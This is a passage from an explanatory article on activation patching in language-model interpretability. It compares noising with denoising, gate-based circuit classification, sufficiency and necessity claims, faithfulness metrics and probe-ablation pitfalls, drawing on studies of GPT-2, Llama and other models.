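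A component that switches on should stay flat and then rise, but 68 of 81 later components followed a roughly straight line. Of those 68, 52 worked against the signal even in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three points, and the lines also predicted the values at points left out of the fit, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

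If that response is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, these heads belong in the right-hand column of the table, and denoising will understate the name movers as much as noising does. The evidence is limited because the response levels off beyond the range Ahmad and colleagues fitted, and they acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line. But it is a reason not to assume that every case of self-repair is an OR gate.

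### Using both directions to find a circuit

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, made the comparison that Zhang and Nanda's denoising-only experiments had left open, for methods that search for circuits automatically. They add a third gate, the ADDER, whose inputs contribute independently. In their toy model all three gates start from the same sum, x, of two inputs that are each 0 or 1:

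- AND: max(0, x − 1), which needs both inputs
- OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is at its maximum with one
- ADDER: x, which rises with each input (in the toy model itself, one of the ADDER's inputs is worth 1.5)

Noising and denoising both detect all the inputs to an ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues therefore classify a connection as AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and ADDER if both do. They make the two searches return the same number of connections, because otherwise the larger circuit would contain extra ADDER connections that would be misclassified as AND or OR.

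The experiments used three search methods on GPT-2 small. ACDC removes connections one at a time and discards those that make little difference, EAP estimates every connection's effect from gradients, and EdgePruning learns which connections to keep. Each method searched for circuits by noising, by denoising and by a combination of the two, on three tasks: IOI, choosing a later year, and subject agreement. The circuits had between 100 and 5,000 connections.

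ACDC and EAP miss inputs to OR gates for different reasons. When ACDC noises the first input, the output doesn't change, so ACDC removes that input permanently. The output then depends on the second input, so ACDC keeps it, and the search order therefore determines which input remains. EAP estimates the effect of each connection with all the others in place, so it misses both inputs.

To check the classification, Chen and colleagues removed either one or two connections into the same component on the IOI task, 30 times per component, and measured the change in KL divergence. For AND gates, removing two connections changed it about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one changed it little. For ADDER gates, removing two changed it clearly more than removing one.

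They then compared circuits of equal size. Removing a complete circuit should leave the model unable to do the task. Removing the circuits found with both directions did more damage than removing those found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For circuits of 1,000 connections, the table shows how much the average difference between two seeds fell, counted in connections.

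| Method | IOI | Later year | Subject agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 21.8 | 23.6 | 19.7 |
| EAP | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| EdgePruning | 89.6 | 97.5 | 108.2 |

Combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as faithfully as noising circuits, and both did better than denoising circuits. This fits the gate account, because a circuit running on its own needs every input to an AND gate but only one input to each OR gate. With EAP, however, noising circuits were clearly less faithful than combined ones, as one would expect if noising with EAP misses every OR connection. Chen and colleagues concede that without a gain in faithfulness it is hard to show that their circuits are better, and they describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

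The classification is also circular. Chen and colleagues define the gates by the disagreement between noising and denoising, so the gates can't be independent evidence for why the two disagree. The removal test helps less than it seems to, because any connection the noising search didn't select is already one whose removal does little.

The metric could also make a search report gates that don't exist. Suppose two purely additive connections each add 6 to a logit difference that is −3 in the corrupted run and 9 in the clean run, with only two possible answers. Noising one connection changes the KL divergence from the clean output by only 0.05, while denoising one changes the divergence from the corrupted output by 2.7. A search with a threshold between these values would label both connections OR. The removal test would support this label, because removing both connections raises the divergence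 from the clean output to about 3. Repeating the classification with logit difference would show how many of the gates depend on using KL divergence.

Comparing the gates with the functions that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the IOI heads provides better support. In the ACDC circuit, AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions. For instance, induction heads needed both duplicate token heads, which detect the repeated name, and previous token heads. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head. The three name movers reached the output through an ADDER gate, so their effects seem to add, instead of the heads acting as substitutes for one another.

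These experiments all used GPT-2 small, which may not be representative. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, have since applied the gates to Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B to track how circuits move during fine-tuning. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, studied seven model families. In five of them, including the Mistral and Llama families but not GPT-2, they found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just written, and reverses more when the previous layer writes more. In those five families, the next layer may partly undo a patch to a layer's output, whether the patch is noising or denoising.

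## When does a patching result justify a claim of sufficiency or necessity?

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a successful denoising patch shows that the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour in the corrupted run, and a noising patch that breaks the behaviour shows that the activations it replaced are necessary to maintain it in the clean run. Neither claim implies the other, as the AND and OR gates showed.

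Researchers often shorten these claims. For instance, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) says of noising that a drop in performance "indicates that the component is necessary". The longer wording is safer because claims of sufficiency and necessity are both relative to a particular run, pair of prompts, metric and threshold.

The choice of threshold alone can change whether a component counts as sufficient or necessary. Suppose components contribute independently to the logit difference, and one of them accounts for 60% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. Denoising that component gives a normalised score of 0.6, and noising it gives 0.4.

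| Score that counts as the behaviour | Denoising reaches 0.6 | Noising leaves 0.4 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Restored | Maintained | Sufficient, not necessary |
| 0.5 | Restored | Broken | Sufficient and necessary |
| 0.9 | Not restored | Broken | Necessary, not sufficient |

The component looks like an input to an OR gate at the lowest threshold and like an input to an AND gate at the highest, but the model contains no gate. Reporting the two scores avoids this misreading.

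### What the rest of the network contributes

A component that is sufficient in this sense still depends on the rest of the model to produce the behaviour. When a patch changes the output from "Paris" to "Rome", the rest of the model determines that the answer should be a city and converts the patched information into logits.

Noising has the corresponding limit that an essential component can show no effect if its contribution is the same in both prompts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model, which answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also did almost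 nothing, even when the other question had a different correct letter. The activations barely varied between questions, so the model needed the neurons' usual output but apparently no question-specific information in it.

Random neurons were a useful control here, but they couldn't show that the signal was generic. Removing any part of a model is likely to do some damage, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a similar control for whole circuits. It compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing randomly chosen components outside it, matched in number and type, and counts only the extra damage as evidence of necessity.

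### Sufficient to restore after which corruption?

The corrupted prompt determines how much a denoising patch has to repair. For example, Zhang and Nanda found a factual-recall peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL that was clear when they corrupted the prompt with Gaussian noise but not prominent when they used token replacement, whichever metric they used.

These patches restored several adjacent layers together, so even a high peak doesn't show that any one layer is sufficient. With Gaussian noise and probability as the metric, restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those from summing the layers' separate effects. Restoring layers one at a time gave only a weak peak.

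In the IOI task, whether the circuit's four S-Inhibition heads are sufficient depends on the corruption method. These heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and then restored the heads. The normalised logit difference reached 1.04, a full recovery, with token replacement but only 0.49 with Gaussian noise.

Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in the name movers' attention. On clean prompts, these heads place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Token replacement swaps the roles of the two names but preserves this pattern. Under noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other, and restoring the S-Inhibition heads doesn't bring back the normal pattern. Noise also largely removes the attention pattern that head 0.10 uses to detect the repeated name, which may be why some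 metrics made this helpful head look harmful.

This is their tentative evidence that noise pushes the model into unfamiliar states, damaging its mechanisms as well as removing information. If so, a denoising patch may fail only because it doesn't repair that damage. But the evidence comes from IOI, not from the factual-recall task with the higher peak, and they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

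Noise doesn't always produce more concentrated effects than token replacement. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, the MLP effects were up to four times more concentrated with replacement, and for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same concentration. On a task that asks for a later year, with probability as the metric, replacement detected three heads and noise detected seven, with only two in common. The results also depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer without any patch.

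### Four tests of a whole circuit

For a whole circuit, "sufficient" usually has a different meaning. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), a study of how GPT-2 Medium handles syllogisms, calls a circuit sufficient if the model still performs the task when every head outside the circuit is ablated. It calls the circuit necessary if ablating its heads lowers performance. Both tests start from the clean run, so a circuit may be called sufficient without any denoising.

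The four tests that Miller and colleagues list support different conclusions:

| Patch | Result that supports the circuit | What that result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Noise the circuit | The behaviour breaks | The rest of the model can't maintain it without the circuit's clean activations |
| Noise everything else | The behaviour survives | The circuit's clean activations are enough even when the rest is corrupted |
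| Denoise the circuit | The behaviour returns | Clean activations in the circuit can restore it in a corrupted run |
| Denoise everything else | The behaviour stays absent | Clean activations outside the circuit are not enough to restore it |

The invented "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit shows why one test isn't enough. Suppose an experimenter proposes that the final neuron is the whole circuit. Noising the neuron removes "Prize" and denoising it brings "Prize" back, so the proposal passes both tests that patch the circuit. It fails the two tests that patch everything else, because noising the rest of the model cuts off the neuron's inputs and "Prize" disappears, while denoising the rest restores those inputs and the neuron fires again.

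Another weakness of denoising the circuit, Miller and colleagues point out, is that clean information can leak from it to the output through connections outside the circuit. Noising all of those connections prevents this.

None of the four tests shows that a circuit is as small as possible, because a circuit containing the entire model would pass them all. The smallest circuit that passes also depends on the test. A circuit that runs by itself needs only one input to each OR gate, whereas Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit whose removal breaks the behaviour needs every input to each OR gate but only one input to each AND gate.

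### How the 87% score changes

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They kept the outputs of the circuit's heads at specified token positions and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over sentences containing three different names. Miller and colleagues changed one part of this procedure at a time.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
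|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from a single corrupted prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Average the percentages of individual prompts | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections at specific positions. Testing it in that form gave a median score well above 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues argue that such a score would have reduced confidence in the circuit and might have led to a different one.

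The last row of the table uses the same model and patch but changes the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Prompts on which the model barely prefers the right name can dominate the second calculation, and a few individual IOI prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. So even the 87% figure describes only the average, and the circuit doesn't match the model on many individual prompts.

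The choice of replacement activations also changes the score that a useless circuit would get. The task of recalling an athlete's sport has three possible answers. If an experimenter replaces all of the model's activations with averages, its accuracy is about 33%, the same as guessing. If the replacements come from a corrupted prompt, the accuracy is 0%, because the athlete in that prompt always plays a different sport.

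### Is there a correct circuit?

Miller and colleagues tested whether these procedures are imperfect ways of measuring the same true circuit. They used models whose algorithm is known because a program called Tracr compiles it directly into the weights. One of these models, X-Proportion, calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". A connection from the input to the second layer's attention head carries information that the model uses only to identify each character's position.

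If an experimenter zeroes a connection that carries position information, that information disappears and the model fails. Copying the connection's value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching. Three automatic search methods, all based on patching, had failed to recover the full circuit when researchers defined the correct circuit by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues defined it by patching, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

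They conclude that no circuit is optimal until the researcher specifies the prompts, the ablation procedure and the metric. In their words, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." They suggest using zero ablation to study why GPT-2 small outputs a name at all, and mean ablation to study how it chooses between names.

Zhang and Nanda, by contrast, recommend defaults: symmetric token replacement, logit difference, and single layers before windows. The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Their main objection to Gaussian noise, that it may damage the model, applies whatever the question, but their preference for logit difference assumes that the question is how the model chooses between two answers. So the defaults can rule out some poor experiments, but they don't identify one correct circuit. They also conflict with part of Miller and colleagues' advice, because zeroing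 activations, like adding noise, can push a model outside its normal range.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces some of these problems to the theory of causation behind patching. On the counterfactual theory, which David Lewis formalised, an effect depends on a cause if it occurs with the cause and would not have occurred without it. Noising a component tests whether the effect would have occurred without it.

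The standard difficulty is overdetermination, as when two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and either rock alone would break it. The bottle still breaks if only one rock is removed, so testing the rocks separately suggests that neither matters. Noising the inputs to an OR gate one at a time runs into the same problem.

Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption. He expects ordinary ablation to find the first cause but not the backup, though it finds the first cause only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for its removal.

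One component can be necessary for a later one, and the later one for the model's output, without the first being necessary for the output. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if no boulder had fallen. Mueller therefore recommends measuring some effects on internal components as well as on the output. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, a published circuit contained a feature for continuing sequences but none of that feature's inputs. By measuring effects on the feature itself, he found earlier features that detect numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

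For redundant causes, he recommends intervening in both directions and keeping a component if disabling it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour. Denoising either rock alone breaks the bottle, so this rule finds both.

The rule can still fail when a behaviour needs any two of three components. Noising one component leaves the other two, so the behaviour survives, and denoising one doesn't restore it because a second is still missing. In either direction, the experimenter has to patch two at once to detect any of them. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 12 components already have 4,096 subsets, and Mueller suggests greedy searches as a compromise.

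### Do language models contain truly redundant causes?

Mueller concedes that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He writes that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Later work has found cases that resemble simultaneous overdetermination, but none is conclusive.

Chen and colleagues found OR gates in GPT-2 small that are candidates, but they defined these gates by the disagreement between noising and denoising. Yavuz ran a more direct test, measuring all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group in three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. Yavuz ran the simpler question "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?", copied 12 neurons'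 activations from that run into the two-step run, and checked whether the model now preferred "Simba".

The preferred answer switched to the intermediate step in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, either of two non-overlapping sets of neurons could cause the switch. The neurons' effects were mostly additive rather than redundant. In a typical case, a scaled sum of their individual effects explained between 84% and 90% of the variation across subsets. Each set pushed the logit difference past zero, and patching more neurons generally pushed it further.

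The number of alternatives also seemed to depend on how close the model was to switching. Separate sets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the other 13. (Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.) Finding several sufficient sets is therefore weaker evidence of redundancy than it sounds.

There is also evidence against complete backup circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies circuits in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B that represent whether something is alive. After removing each model's circuit, the researchers searched the remaining connections for a replacement. The best replacement had a faithfulness of 0.0004, compared with at least 0.85 for the original circuits. A separate second circuit that their gradient-based search could detect is therefore unlikely. But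 the test can't rule out redundancy inside the original circuit, because removing the circuit also removes any redundant routes it contains.

### High sufficiency with low necessity

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) report what looks like redundancy in Llama 3.1 8B. They studied word pairs, including hypernyms, where the second word is more general ("dog" and "animal"), and hyponyms, where it is more specific ("dog" and "beagle"). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the relation from the model's activations. They also used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into thousands of features, and selected the 256 with the largest probe weights for each relation.

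To measure sufficiency, they injected these features into unrelated word pairs and recorded the net share of pairs that the probe switched to the target relation. To measure necessity, they set the features to zero in pairs with the relation and recorded how often the probe stopped identifying it correctly. The margin is the target relation's logit minus the highest logit among the other relations, in standardised units.

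| Relation | Switched after injection | Lost after ablation | Margin change, injection | Margin change, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.66 | 0.24 | +2.14 | −0.35 |
| Antonyms | 0.79 | 0.62 | +1.88 | −0.49 |
| Hypernyms | 0.69 | 0.35 | +3.07 | −0.18 |
| Hyponyms | 0.75 | 0.41 | +2.97 | −0.94 |

Diera and Scherp conclude that the model encodes hypernyms redundantly and hyponyms in a more compact set of features. The evidence for this contrast comes from the margins, where ablation did about five times as much damage for hyponyms as for hypernyms. The gap between the first two columns is 0.34 for both relations and larger for synonyms, so it doesn't support the contrast.

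Even so, an OR gate can't explain this result, because a linear probe adds up its inputs. Low necessity here can mean that many other features each contribute a little evidence of the relation. Diera and Scherp also measured the probe's decisions, not Llama's own output, and they make no claim about the words the model would predict.

### Removing a direction without removing the information

A failed ablation may also have left the information in place. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) examines a common procedure in which researchers train a linear probe, delete the direction it uses from the activations, and treat a drop in task performance as evidence that the model needed the information. The deletion can miss a second copy of the information. For example, if a layer stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe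 fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly.

Jiang trained four-layer models on three tasks: tracking whether a sequence of bits has an odd number of ones, combining permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting the probe's direction, he trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. Because the information could usually still be recovered, a small drop in task performance after the deletion doesn't show that the model can do without it. A large drop shows that the model is sensitive to the deleted direction.

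His alternative is to keep deleting directions and training new probes until no linear probe does better than chance, or until the budget runs out. He then compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. On the bit and permutation tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%, which made the information seem irrelevant. Repeated deletion removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while random deletions removed at most 4%.

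The improved test still has limits. In two larger pretrained models, the budget usually ran out before the probes fell to chance. A model might also store information in a non-linear form that linear probes can't detect. In one run of a small model on the bit task, the probes fell to chance but performance didn't drop.

Jiang's objection applies to the necessity scores from Diera and Scherp, who kept the original probe after ablating its features. A new probe might still have identified the relation. A similar caution applies to noising a whole attention head. If the behaviour survives, the model didn't need that head's clean activation, though it may still need the same information from somewhere else. For example, Jiang found that copying the clean residual stream into the corrupted run at one late layer of a pretrained Mamba model restored 97.5% of the logit gap on the bit task, yet deleting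 the probe's direction near that layer barely hurt performance.
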